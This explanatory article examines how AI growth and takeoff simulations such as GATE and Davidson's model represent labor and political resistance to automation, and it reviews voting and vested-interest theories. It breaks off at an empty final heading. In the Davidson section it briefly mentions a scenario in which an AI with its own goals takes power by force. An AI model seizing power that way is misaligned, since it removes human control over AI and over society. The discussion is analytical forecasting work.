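# Political and labor resistance to automation in AI growth simulations

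## What an AI growth simulation calculates

An AI growth simulation is a computer model that links investment in AI to the tasks AI can do and to economic output over time. Economists and AI forecasters use these models to estimate how fast machines could take over human work and how fast output would then grow. Political and labor resistance to automation consists of actions people take to slow automation or set terms for it. Unions write limits into contracts, legislatures ban certain uses of machines, local councils refuse building permits, and voters turn against governments that allow job losses. Most simulations leave these reactions out or represent them as a fixed delay. How much this treatment matters depends on how the simulations work and where a reaction to job loss could enter the calculation.

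### The loop from investment to output

*GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model from the research institute Epoch AI, is a convenient example because its documentation covers every step. In the model, investors pay for chips, data centers, and research into better chips and algorithms. The model combines these into effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations the hardware can perform multiplied by a factor for how much the software gets out of each operation. Researchers have found that better algorithms halve the raw computation needed to reach a given accuracy every 9 to 16 months. Hardware is hard to expand quickly, however. A chip plant takes roughly two years to go from construction to production, and in GATE the cost of adding chips rises more than quadratically with the speed at which the economy adds them.

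Computing power then raises capability, the share of work tasks that AI could perform at a given date. GATE ranks all tasks from the easiest for AI to the hardest. Capability stays flat until effective compute passes a threshold. Above it, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points, up to 100 percent. Nobody knows how much more effective compute it would take to get from the threshold to 100 percent. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20 percent of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Under a rule like GATE's, his best guess implies 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

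The next step is deployment, the share of work tasks that AI performs. For each task, GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" by dividing the computing power available for running AI on the task by the computing power needed to do one human's work. The model deploys these workers where the benefit exceeds the cost, which raises output. Households consume part of the output. The rest is invested in more chips, research and ordinary capital, and the loop starts again.

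Davidson's simulation estimates how much AI would speed up its own development. With his best-guess settings, AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent in about 12 years if human investment alone drove progress. When he let AI do part of the research and enlarge the economy that pays for it, this took about 5 years, and the median over many runs with varied assumptions was about 3. These numbers date from 2023 and rest on guesses. Epoch AI cautions that its own model's results are conditional forecasts, more useful for the broad dynamics than for the quantities, and the same applies to Davidson's model.

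Within the larger loop is a shorter one, in which AI companies use AI to do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) tests whether this loop could set off such an explosion using a number, r, which exceeds 1 when growth in research labor outruns the diminishing returns to research. The paper cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI, with substantial uncertainty. If r stayed at those levels after full automation of AI research, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The paper concludes that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level that would start this process, but that newer systems are probably close. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labor, computing power for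 experiments and data as inputs that might run short, which could still hold the process back. The shorter loop matters for the study of resistance because it runs through a handful of laboratories, so a strike by dockworkers, for example, would not directly affect it.

### Capability, deployment and takeoff

Davidson says that AI can "readily" perform a task if organizations would profit from reorganizing their work around it and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. By this definition, AI can readily perform tasks that people are still doing. A port operator may know that software could run its cranes more profitably and still employ people to run them five years later. Davidson acknowledges that his framework ignores lags between developing AI and deploying it.

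A friction is anything that holds deployment below capability. Some frictions are not political, such as the operator's need to rewire the cranes, test the software and wait for parts. Others come from people who stand to lose from deployment. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hours by workers whose tasks are taken over by machines. It follows deployment, but workers can start to fear it as soon as someone demonstrates the machine. GATE offers two extreme assumptions, that displaced workers move at once to tasks machines cannot yet do or that they leave the labor force for good.

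Takeoff is a rapid acceleration of AI capability and, in these models, of economic growth. Davidson mainly measures it by capability, as the years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He also mentions an alternative based on output, the years it takes for growth in gross domestic product to rise from 5 percent a year to 30 percent. The two measures can differ widely because bottlenecks may hold down output long after the software is ready. Workplace resistance affects output first, and slows capability growth only if lower output or lower profits from AI leave less money for chips and research.

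Thirty percent a year is also the usual threshold for explosive growth. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts growth as explosive in any year when world output exceeds 130 percent of its previous peak, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't qualify. An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

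### Why the slowest tasks govern output

Simulations of this kind combine tasks into output with a standard formula. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the models, write it as

Y = (∫ y_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Y is output and y_i is the amount of task i that gets done. The tasks fill a line of length one (economists speak of a "unit mass"), so half the line is half of all tasks. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At ρ = 1 the formula is plain addition, and extra crane work fully replaces missing paperwork. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the same at every point, which is why economists call this a constant-elasticity formula. GATE allows only negative values of ρ, which make tasks complements: each needs the others.

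The effect of a negative ρ is easiest to see at ρ = −1, where each task enters the sum as 1 divided by its amount and the formula then takes the reciprocal of the sum. A task done 100 times adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a task done once adds 1, so the result depends mostly on the scarce tasks. Similarly, if automated cranes empty a ship in an hour but a human crew still needs a day to release the fastenings on the containers, the ship stays in port for a day.

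Suppose machines perform half of all tasks in unlimited quantity while people continue doing the other half as before. At ρ = −1, output doubles and then stops growing. If machines perform 90 percent of tasks this way, output rises to ten times its original level. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, output rises to four times its original level in the first case and a hundred times in the second. The GATE paper nevertheless reports that the assumption about where workers go typically has modest effects on the path of output growth, so these limiting cases are not a substitute for a full run of the model.

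According to Trammell and Korinek, when strongly complementary inputs grow at different speeds, output growth settles toward that of the slowest input. Economists disagree about how long slow tasks will persist. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks "weak links". In its simulation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, simulated income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. The paper is a draft, and its numbers may change. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A union or legislature that keeps a task with humans deliberately creates a weak link, so a small group of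 workers could in principle reduce output by more than their share of the work.

### Fixed friction and endogenous resistance

A fixed friction is a delay or cost of adoption that the modeler sets in advance and that does not change with what happens in the simulation. In its simplest form, deployment closes a constant fraction of its gap to capability each year:

deployment next year = deployment now + k × (capability − deployment now)

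with k constant. Endogenous resistance is resistance whose strength the simulation itself determines, from displacement or the fear of it. In the same equation, k becomes a quantity that falls as job losses mount. (A full set of equations has to cover the time politics takes and the effect of paying workers to accept machines.)

In an invented port with 1,000 workers, machines could do 60 percent of the tasks but so far do none. Traffic stays level, so jobs disappear in proportion to the tasks that machines take over. If k stays at one fifth, machines do 12 percent of the tasks after one year, 21.6 percent after two and 29.3 percent after three. In a second version, the union wins a contract that halves k once more than 100 workers have lost their jobs. The first year is the same, with 120 jobs lost, but under the contract machines do 16.8 percent of the tasks after two years and 21.1 percent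 after three.

A modeler could reproduce that slower path by choosing a smaller fixed k from the start, but the match would fail as soon as anything else in the simulation changed. If the machines could do only 40 percent of the tasks, 80 jobs would disappear in the first year and the union would not get its contract until a year later. Faster technology triggers resistance sooner, and slower technology may never trigger it. A fixed k does not respond to job losses, so a modeler who fits it to the slow automation of the past assumes the same delay in a future where jobs disappear much faster.

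### Where resistance could act

A restriction is a contract clause, law, permit refusal or tax that slows deployment, makes it more expensive or forbids it. In the simulation, it has to change one of four quantities.

In the equation above, k is the speed of deployment. At the port, a contract might limit the operator to automating two cranes a year. As long as k stays above zero and capability eventually stops rising, deployment catches up with capability, so this kind of restriction only delays automation.

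A restriction can also reduce the set of tasks AI is allowed to do. A protected task is one that AI could do but that a restriction reserves for humans, as when a safety law requires a person to fasten every container. Deployment then stays below capability, however many years pass. The restriction reduces output by more as the technology improves. If a rule protects a tenth of all tasks and machines double the output of the rest, total output at ρ = −1 rises by a factor of 1.82, compared with 2 without the rule. If machines make the output of the other tasks unlimited, the same rule limits total output to ten times its starting level, unless workers move into the protected tasks.

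Resistance can also enter a simulation through the cost of replacing a worker. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine once a dollar spent renting the machine produces at least as much as a dollar spent on wages. Severance pay, a tax on automated equipment or a levy on each container that no human handled would all delay the switch. The faster machines improve, the shorter the delay. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. At 3 points a year, with wages and rental prices steady, a levy that makes machines 30 percent more expensive delays the switch by about nine years. At 30 points a year, the same levy delays it by less than one year.

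Finally, resistance can limit the construction of computing capacity. A county can refuse a permit for a data center, or a government can tax chips or cap the size of training runs. GATE lets users impose similar caps and hardware taxes. These measures come before capability in the loop, so they slow AI in every occupation at once, along with the research loop inside the laboratories. The people who can block construction are often neighbors of the site, who may have lost no jobs to AI. If they refuse a project, it may move elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could limit AI development and deployment enough to prevent explosive growth, but they argue that this would generally take lasting global coordination, and they doubt that governments could sustain it as the cost of training AI falls.

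## How existing simulations treat regulation and resistance

*GATE* lets users cap the size of training runs or tax chips, but they must set either one before the simulation starts, and job losses during the run do not change it. Other modelers adjust for political obstacles by judgment after the run, or assume that people will keep certain tasks forever. In each case, the modeler decides how strong the obstacle is, and displaced workers do not affect it.

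### A planner with one household

GATE contains no separate companies, workers or governments. A single decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, chooses how much of its output the economy consumes, how much it invests in chips, research and ordinary capital, which tasks it automates and where people work. The planner picks the whole path in advance so as to make this sum as large as possible:

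∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, n is population growth, and η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. Because there is only one c(t), everyone consumes the same amount whatever happens to their job.

In an invented economy of 100 people, each person produces and consumes one unit a year. AI takes over the work of 20 people who can do nothing else, and total output rises to 150 units. If the economy consumes all of it, consumption per person rises from 1 to 1.5, and in the planner's sum the 20 people without work gain as much as everyone else. In a market economy with no transfers, those 20 people would lose their entire income and would have good reason to contact their union or member of parliament. GATE in effect assumes that compensation is so complete that nobody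 has a reason to object, and that paying it costs nothing.

The model also has no wages, which Epoch AI lists among its limitations, so a run cannot show how much pay a displaced worker has lost. It has no figure for unemployment either, even in the setting where workers cannot change tasks. The paper describes these workers as leaving the labor force for good, but in its equations the people attached to an automated task stay there, and digital workers add to what they produce. In the default setting, the planner moves people to the remaining human tasks at once, although the paper cites research on large economic shocks that typically finds substantial obstacles to moving between industries, occupations and regions.

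Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, calls the planner a reasonable place to start but notes that it limits the policy questions the model can be used to study. He recommends adding taxes and subsidies on investment, which he thinks would be easy and could have large effects on timelines. He also points out that AI research can cause harms that investors ignore, such as political instability, lost control of weapons and biological hazards, so slower development might be better for society. Golub treats instability as a cost that AI imposes on others, but to work as resistance, it would also have to change what companies may build or deploy.

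The GATE paper leaves regulation of occupations to future work. Epoch AI hopes to add rules that restrict the automation of certain jobs, such as those of lawyers and judges. The existing equations could accommodate such a rule. They set the number of digital workers on a task to zero as long as the task is beyond AI's capability, and a legal ban could do the same for a task that AI can do. However, GATE's tasks differ only in difficulty and do not belong to occupations, so a modeler would first have to decide how difficult a judge's work is. A list of protected occupations would also still be a fixed friction unless it grew as displacement rose.

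### What the dampening add-ons change

Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that GATE, with its default settings, predicts that growth in world output may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. In the model, reaching the stricter threshold of 30 percent growth requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

The speed of the change explains much of this result. In the default settings, tasks complement each other fairly strongly (ρ = −0.65). If AI did 30 percent of tasks in unlimited quantity and everyone moved to the rest, the combined input of human and AI labor would still rise to about 2.5 times its starting level. That is an increase of about 20 percent a year if spread over five years, but less than 5 percent a year over twenty. A restriction that only delays deployment can therefore greatly reduce growth even if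 the economy eventually reaches the same level.

Potlogea and Ho did not believe the default numbers. The model predicted growth of 23 percent for 2027, which they called extremely unlikely, and they looked for forces that might bring it down. They settled on three optional add-ons:

- The R&D wedge covers the benefits of research that developers cannot capture. It makes investors act as if research were less productive than it is.
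- Investor uncertainty gives the planner a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can reach 100 percent.
- Labor reallocation frictions keep all workers in their original tasks.

With all three add-ons turned on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. East Asian economies grew at about that rate in their best years of the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. Comparing the 12 percent figure with the 20 percent figure understates the add-ons' effect, because the 12 percent figure is for a higher level of automation.

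None of the add-ons is political. The third concerns workers, but it slows growth only because displaced workers do not move to the tasks that humans still do. These workers do not bargain or vote. The second is closer to a restriction, since a ceiling at 30 percent of tasks would have the same effect on output whether technology or law imposed it. But the modeler sets the probability of the ceiling, and that probability does not rise with layoffs. The ceiling also never takes effect, because in GATE the true path always ends in full automation.

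These results also assume that the economy uses AI wherever the planner finds it worthwhile. Potlogea and Ho note that full automation means AI systems are capable of every task, even if they do not yet perform them all. If AI could do 30 percent of tasks in a country but contracts and laws kept most of those tasks with people, the model would not support a forecast of 20 percent growth.

Potlogea and Ho raise political resistance when they discuss investment. According to the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, far more than the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centers. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that. The R&D wedge hardly changes it. Adding investor uncertainty lowers initial investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, still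 far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the rest of the gap may exist because investors expect governments to put up barriers to AI adoption or tax its profits heavily. Other possible explanations are uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work, investors' psychology and errors in the model, and they cannot tell which matters most. If investors do expect a backlash, that expectation could slow AI before any legislature acts.

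Potlogea and Ho worry that each time modelers add a bottleneck, they may be forcing the model toward a desired outcome. Adding resistance carries the same risk, because a modeler can produce almost any growth path by making workers' response strong enough. The strength of the response therefore has to be based on evidence about what workers, voters and governments do.

### Davidson's corrections after the run

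Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, advances in time steps and sets the world's investment by rules of thumb instead of a planner's decisions. One rule describes a social reaction to AI, in which the world "wakes up" to what AI could do once it could readily automate 6 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Human labor and capital in hardware research then grow by about 17 percent a year instead of 4 percent. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run, which produces the most advanced new model, triples every year until it reaches a ceiling. Davidson calls his assumptions about investment "hacky", but they show that a simulation can include people who change their behavior when AI crosses a threshold. The people who react in his model are investors, but a modeler could also give workers a threshold.

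In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson uses his own judgment to adjust for the deployment lags that the simulation leaves out. He expects these lags to make takeoff about 30 percent longer, because companies need time to put AI to work in their own research, workers need time to move to other tasks, and developers need time to gather data. He also raises the probability of a sudden jump in capability, which would shorten takeoff. His median stays at about 3 years, but he puts the chance that takeoff lasts longer than 20 years at one in ten, while the simulation gives the same chance of it lasting longer than 12.5 years.

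The correction covers ordinary testing and gradual release, but not unusually large efforts to slow down, such as a delay of more than six months out of concern about catastrophic risks. Davidson also doubts that delays will be long in AI research and chip production, where they would matter most for capability. Neither deals directly with the public, so he expects fewer regulations there and less backlash from customers who distrust AI. This reasoning may not hold for opponents who aren't customers. Engineers in a chip plant can join a union, and neighbors of a new plant can oppose its permit.

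Davidson's best guess is that takeoff would last 5 years with AI's help and 12 years without it, which gives a rough idea of how much a refusal to use AI could slow capability growth. In the 12-year case, developers build ever better AI for demonstrations, but nobody puts it to work, even in the laboratories. If workers kept AI out of most of the economy but the laboratories and chipmakers used it freely, takeoff in the model would last between 5 and 12 years. A real takeoff could last longer than 12 years, because Davidson sets the growth of human investment in advance, so investors in his model keep spending even if nobody buys what they build.

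Regulation and resistance would affect output more than AI capability. In the median of Davidson's runs, five years before AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, world output is growing fast enough to double in 8.4 years. One year before that point, it is growing fast enough to double in 0.7 years. Davidson notes that these growth rates are probably too high because the model leaves out deployment lags.

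The full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI changes the economy and the rest of the world. The report gives regulation as one reason the two might differ. If regulations and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy and ease slowly over several decades, a fast capabilities takeoff leads to a slow impact takeoff. Impact takeoff can also be the faster of the two, because more advanced AI may face shorter delays. In the extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until an AI with its own goals takes power by force.

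The second possibility affects how people should read the economic data. Davidson expects deployment lags to make the time between AI that adds $10 trillion a year to world output and AI that could kill everyone many years shorter than in the model. He thinks the dangerous AI could even come first. Successful workplace resistance would make this more likely, since growth would look normal while the laboratories kept improving their systems.

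### Firms that compare costs

Jones and Tonetti replace the planner with competitive firms that respond to wages and to the rental price of machines. A firm's choice between a machine and a person depends only on the productivity of each, the machine's rent and the worker's wage. If displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and wages fall, people stay cheaper than machines for longer. This market effect slows automation without any contract or law.

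The model also assumes that once a firm automates a task, the task never returns to people. Jones and Tonetti consider this plausible because their data cover periods of a decade or more. The assumption is restrictive for a study of resistance. A union can win back automated work, and a legislature can ban a machine already in use, but the model allows for neither.

One of their calculations resembles a complete ban on new automation. It assumes that American businesses automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did. Nearly all the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined quantity of labor and capital) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines contributed little by themselves because the tasks people still did held output back.

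Jones and Tonetti compare three future paths. On the first, machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive. On the second, people permanently keep a small set of tasks, and long-run growth falls to the rate at which people themselves become more productive. The third lies between these two, and the owners of capital receive a constant share of income. Output per person is nearly the same on all three paths for the next 75 years.

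The path on which people keep some tasks would look the same whether a law reserved those tasks or machines were unable to do them. So the result suggests that permanently protecting a few tasks would reduce output very little for decades, because automation in this simulation is slow. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than it would be if growth did not accelerate. As long as people still do many tasks anyway, protecting a few makes little difference. If AI took over all other tasks within ten years, the protected ones would limit output almost immediately.

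Jones and Tonetti base the slow pace of automation in their model on the historical rate. If unions or regulators slowed automation after 1950, that rate already includes their effect, and the model projects it into the future at the same strength without representing unions or regulators explicitly. The historical rate is also uncertain because Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks that machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT, which they call the main weakness of their results so far.

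### Where job losses would have to enter

Neither GATE nor the Full Takeoff Model has an equation in which displacing workers changes what AI is allowed to do. Jones and Tonetti's rule for automating a task has no such term either. Adding one would be easiest in the Full Takeoff Model. At each step, it already calculates how many tasks AI could do and then updates investment, so another line of code could count displaced workers and tighten a restriction on AI. The modeler would first have to separate deployment from capability, since the simulation treats them as equal.

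The planner in GATE has foresight, so if rapid layoffs would lead to a ban, it would take this into account from the start. It might automate more slowly to stay below the level of layoffs that provokes the ban, or automate as much as possible before the ban arrived. Real companies do not coordinate in this way. An employer that dismisses 200 people adds very little to national job losses, and if it waits, its competitors may provoke the ban anyway. A planner model would therefore probably exaggerate how well the economy avoids political trouble.

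Some of GATE's add-ons offer a way around this. With the R&D wedge, the planner misjudges the returns to research and sticks to its original plan even when research turns out better than expected. With investor uncertainty, the planner makes a new plan whenever it learns more about how far automation can go. A modeler could treat politics in either way. Investors might ignore the possibility of a backlash until a law passes, or they might revise their expectations after every strike and election. The second version would slow investment earlier, before a law passes.

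Everyone in GATE consumes the same amount, so compensating displaced workers cannot make them better off or less likely to object. A model of resistance needs at least two groups with separate incomes, so that one can become worse off while the economy grows.

### Whether regulation could prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu treat regulation as one of nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation of the training and deployment of AI will prevent such growth. They are still uncertain, for other reasons, that it will happen, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

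They see some truth in the objection because training advanced AI takes enormous computing facilities, which governments can find and control, and because a visible failure of an AI system could frighten people into action. They say governments could restrict the largest training runs, forbid the use of AI without enough human supervision in activities such as court proceedings or hospital care, or use intellectual property law to keep data away from developers. They mention privacy, intellectual property, legal liability and general apprehension about powerful technology as motives for regulation, but not job loss.

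Their main reason for doubt is the size of the reward. AI that could replace most human labor might increase output by several orders of magnitude and bring a decisive military advantage. Both would give governments a reason to permit AI and companies a reason to evade the rules. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to be more like the control of nuclear weapons, which has not stopped their spread, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

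Training costs could also fall very far, which would make enforcement harder. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence requires no more energy or data than one person uses. If AI came close to that efficiency, training it could become as common as raising a child, and a government would need to monitor it.

This argument works well against limits on training but less well against rules for particular jobs. A court can tell whether a human judge is presiding, and a union can see whether its members are still operating the cranes, however cheaply someone has trained an AI elsewhere. Inspectors and complaints from workers can enforce such rules without worldwide surveillance. The argument from reward still applies, because keeping a task with people costs more as AI improves. But job losses may also increase, and with them the number of people who want to keep the rule. Erdil and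 Besiroglu do not compare these pressures.

Their historical example has a similar gap. From the 1780s, England forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export certain machines. Smugglers took both out anyway, along with blueprints, and England had given up the restrictions by the 1840s. The case shows how hard it was to keep industrial technology from spreading abroad. But England was trying to keep the benefits of its machines for itself, so the case gives little information about workers who want to keep a machine out of their own workplace.

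Erdil and Besiroglu also test fixed delays in a simple growth model and find that growth is only slightly lower if investment takes a few years to produce additional AI workers. The cost of AI matters more. When the economy invests a fifth of its output, growth reaches 30 percent a year as long as an AI system that does one person's work costs no more than about $15,000. Their rough estimate of the cost, assuming software as efficient as the brain, is also about $15,000. A tax that doubled the cost would therefore keep growth below 30 percent at first. But they expect hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years. If the cost of an AI worker fell as fast, a tax that held it at $30,000 would have to rise from 100 percent of the untaxed cost to 300 percent after about two and a half years and 700 percent after about five.

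Resistance could prevent explosive growth by slowing automation without stopping it. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that automating 90 percent of tasks at ρ = −1 would raise output a hundredfold if people moved to the remaining tasks, but that even this growth would not be explosive if it took long enough. Spread evenly, the increase would be less than 30 percent a year over more than about 17.5 years, 10 percent a year over 48 years, or 3 percent a year over about 156 years. Workers and voters who delayed AI for a few decades could prevent explosive growth and still live through the fastest sustained growth in history.

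## Economic theory of who blocks automation, and when

Modelers could derive the strength of resistance from models in political economy rather than set it by hand. This branch of economics studies how groups with conflicting interests set policy. In its models, voters, workers or rulers decide how much automation to allow, and their decision depends on who gains, who loses and who holds power. The models differ on whether more automation increases or reduces opposition.

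### Votes over wages and capital income

In *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025) model an economy in which households vote on how much to automate. Firms replace labor with capital, which changes productivity and reduces the share of national income that goes to wages. How much automation a household wants depends on how much it relies on wages versus income from capital, such as dividends, interest and rent.

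A simplified derivation shows why. Let a be the level of automation, Y output per household, and λ (lambda) labor's share of output. A household that earns ℓ times the average wage and owns k times the average amount of capital has the income

y = Y × [λℓ + (1 − λ)k]

A little more automation changes this income by

dy/da = Y′ × [λℓ + (1 − λ)k] + λ′ × Y × (ℓ − k)

where Y′ and λ′ are the changes in output and in labor's share. The first term is the household's part of any extra output. The second term appears because automation moves income from wages to capital. Since λ′ is negative, this shift hurts every household whose ℓ is larger than its k.

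In Jacobs and Zamparelli's model, a competitive market automates up to the point where output is highest. At that point, a small change in automation has almost no effect on output, so it helps or hurts a household mainly by changing how income is split between wages and capital. A household with average wages and a fifth of the average capital would have been better off if automation had stopped earlier. A household with average wages and five times the average capital would gain from more automation, even though output would fall.

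Jacobs and Zamparelli use the median voter theorem to turn these wishes into a policy. If every household prefers levels of automation closer to its favorite, the median household's favorite beats any alternative in a majority vote. When wealth is more concentrated than labor income, that household depends mainly on wages, so a democracy automates less than the market would. They also consider a plutocracy, where each dollar, rather than each person, has one vote. The deciding dollar then belongs to a rich household, and the country may automate too much. More concentrated wealth increases both the shortfall in the democracy and the excess in the plutocracy.

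Jacobs and Zamparelli calibrated their model to US data and found that a change of political regime could shift labor's share of income substantially. Real countries fall between the model's two regimes, since people vote but money also pays for lobbying and campaigns. The theory also assumes that every vote, or every dollar, carries equal influence, so it leaves out organizing capacity, the ability of affected workers to turn their grievances into restrictions on automation.

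Automation may itself concentrate wealth. In the model in *The rise of the 1% and the fall of the labor share* (Jacobs, 2025), automation moves income to wealthy households, which save more of it. Their savings lower the interest rate, and cheaper borrowing leads firms to automate further. If this loop operates, the median household's share of capital falls as AI spreads, and so does the level of automation it would vote for. A simulation that holds the distribution of wealth constant would leave out this source of resistance.

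A democracy may be right to automate less than the market would. Jacobs and Zamparelli show that, under conditions they consider plausible, the market automates more than is best for social welfare. The market's level of automation maximizes output, regardless of who receives it.

### Why opposition can fall as automation spreads

In a hypothetical economy, automation raises output from 100 to 110 but lowers labor's share from 60 to 50 percent. Before automation, a household with average wages and a fifth of the average capital receives 60 from wages and 8 from capital. Afterward it receives 55 and 11, so its income falls from 68 to 66 and it objects to automation. If output instead rises to 200 and labor's share falls to 30 percent, the household receives 60 from wages and 28 from capital, so its income rises to 88 and it consents.

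| Household | Output 100, labor share 60% | Output 110, labor share 50% | Output 200, labor share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wages, a fifth of average capital | 68 | 66 | 88 |
| Average wages, no capital | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| No wages after automation, a fifth of average capital | 68 | 11 | 28 |

Opposition therefore need not rise steadily with automation. When output goes from 100 to 110, every household with average wages and less than a third of the average capital loses. When output goes from 100 to 200, no household with average wages loses, and those with any capital gain.

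However, the economy may never reach 200 if it has to pass through 110 first, because voters who think only about next year's income will stop it at 100. A voter with 30 years of work ahead of her would lose 2 a year during the wait and gain 20 a year afterward, so she should accept the change if she expects the wait to last less than about 27 years. But she also has to believe that the boom will come and that she will still have a job when it does.

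A worker who loses all wage income receives only 28 when output is 200, which is 40 less than before. Suppose that each ordinary household owns a fifth of the average capital, that the rest belongs to a rich group too small to affect a vote, and that workers who keep their jobs split the wages equally. If 40 percent of workers lose their jobs, the other 60 percent each have an income of 128, so a majority still gains. If 60 percent lose their jobs, a majority is left with 28. Average income among ordinary households is 88 in both cases, so a simulation that tracked only average income would not show whether a majority favored or opposed AI.

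*Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (Roy and Saha, 2025) models an election in which workers face this kind of gamble. Parties compete by promising limits on automation and a division of the surplus it produces. When automation is highly productive, the outcome is as much automation as possible, with the entire surplus going to the working population. Every worker is then at risk of redundancy, but most can expect to earn more than their old wage. According to the summary in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026), other levels of productivity or distributions of skill lead to moderate automation and no redistribution. If AI is as productive as growth simulations assume, this theory predicts that democracies will support automation, provided voters trust the winning party to distribute the surplus as promised.

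*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes the opposite order, in which workers gain first and lose later. While labor is scarce, nearly all the benefit of automation goes to workers, because machines free them for tasks that only people can do. Later, total wages peak and then fall while output keeps rising. In an illustration with ten units of capital for each unit of labor, full automation multiplies output by eleven. When machines do ten elevenths (91 percent) of tasks, workers receive one eleventh of that output, the same amount they earned before there were any machines.

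Under the constant-elasticity formula from the growth models, the decline could be sudden. In the same illustration at ρ = −1, wages peak at about 4.7 times their starting level when machines do 70 percent of tasks. At 91 percent, wages are nearly four fifths below that peak. Workers without capital would vote for more automation until it reached 70 percent, then oppose any further increase. If AI took over the last 20 percentage points in two years, wages might collapse before a legislature could pass a restriction. The illustration holds capital fixed, and faster accumulation would postpone the peak.

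These results make labor's share of income a poor measure of how strongly workers will resist automation. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that wages can rise while labor's share falls, and that the share at which wages are highest depends only on the ratio of capital to labor. A simulation that tightened restrictions whenever labor's share fell would have workers resisting automation in years when their pay was rising.

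Automation can raise total wages and still leave some households worse off. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) calculates a case in which automation by competing firms raises total consumption by 18 percent, from 1.246 to 1.474, and also raises the economy's total wage bill. Low-skilled households with little wealth nevertheless consume less than they would without automation. A tax high enough to stop automation would protect these households' wages, but it would also eliminate the gain in total consumption and reduce the capital stock from 4.144 to 2.540. A simulation of resistance would therefore need groups that differ in both skill and wealth.

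### Workers with old skills

Many workers own little capital but have spent years learning a skill that a new machine can make worthless. *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996) models an economy in which each skill is specific to one technology and people vote on whether to allow a newer one. Those who have mastered the existing technology vote to keep it. Once they are no longer a majority, the new technology enters, and another group learns to use it and then has a reason to block the next one. Blocking can therefore recur in cycles, with periods of growth between periods of stagnation.

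How long a block lasts depends on how quickly generations replace each other. If every worker has the old skill at first, careers last 40 years and equal numbers retire each year, holders of the old skill keep their majority for 20 years. This could delay AI for much longer than the few years that the whole takeoff takes in Davidson's simulation. But the cycle also requires young workers who expect to earn a living from the new technology. If AI improves so fast that nobody can master one version before the next replaces it, or if it needs no skilled operators, young people have less reason to vote for it, and the block might outlast the generation that began it.

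The loss of skill also matters in *Automation and redistribution*, which models firms and workers that can spend resources on production or on political influence, including lobbying and campaign contributions. Automation that reduces the need for skill, with AI as the main example, intensifies the conflict over income even as it weakens workers, while automation that only adds equipment, such as robots, leads to less conflict. AI could therefore provoke more political activity than earlier machines did without producing more restrictions, because workers would have less power to win them.

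Resistance can spread beyond the people who lose their jobs to AI. Roy and Saha, in *Electoral politics over automation in a dual economy*, study a developing country with an advanced sector and a backward one. Low-skilled workers who lose their jobs in the advanced sector look for work in the backward sector, which lowers wages there. If the backward sector is large, the model predicts full resistance to automation. Without this effect on wages, voters allow more automation and protect only high-skilled jobs in the advanced sector. The same could happen in rich countries. If laid-off office workers applied for jobs in shops and care homes, the people already working there would have a reason to oppose the automation of office work.

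This affects how a simulation should treat movement between jobs. In GATE's default setting, displaced workers move to other tasks immediately, which seems to remove their grievance, but in Roy and Saha's dual economy such movement increases the number of people with a grievance.

### Rulers who fear losing power

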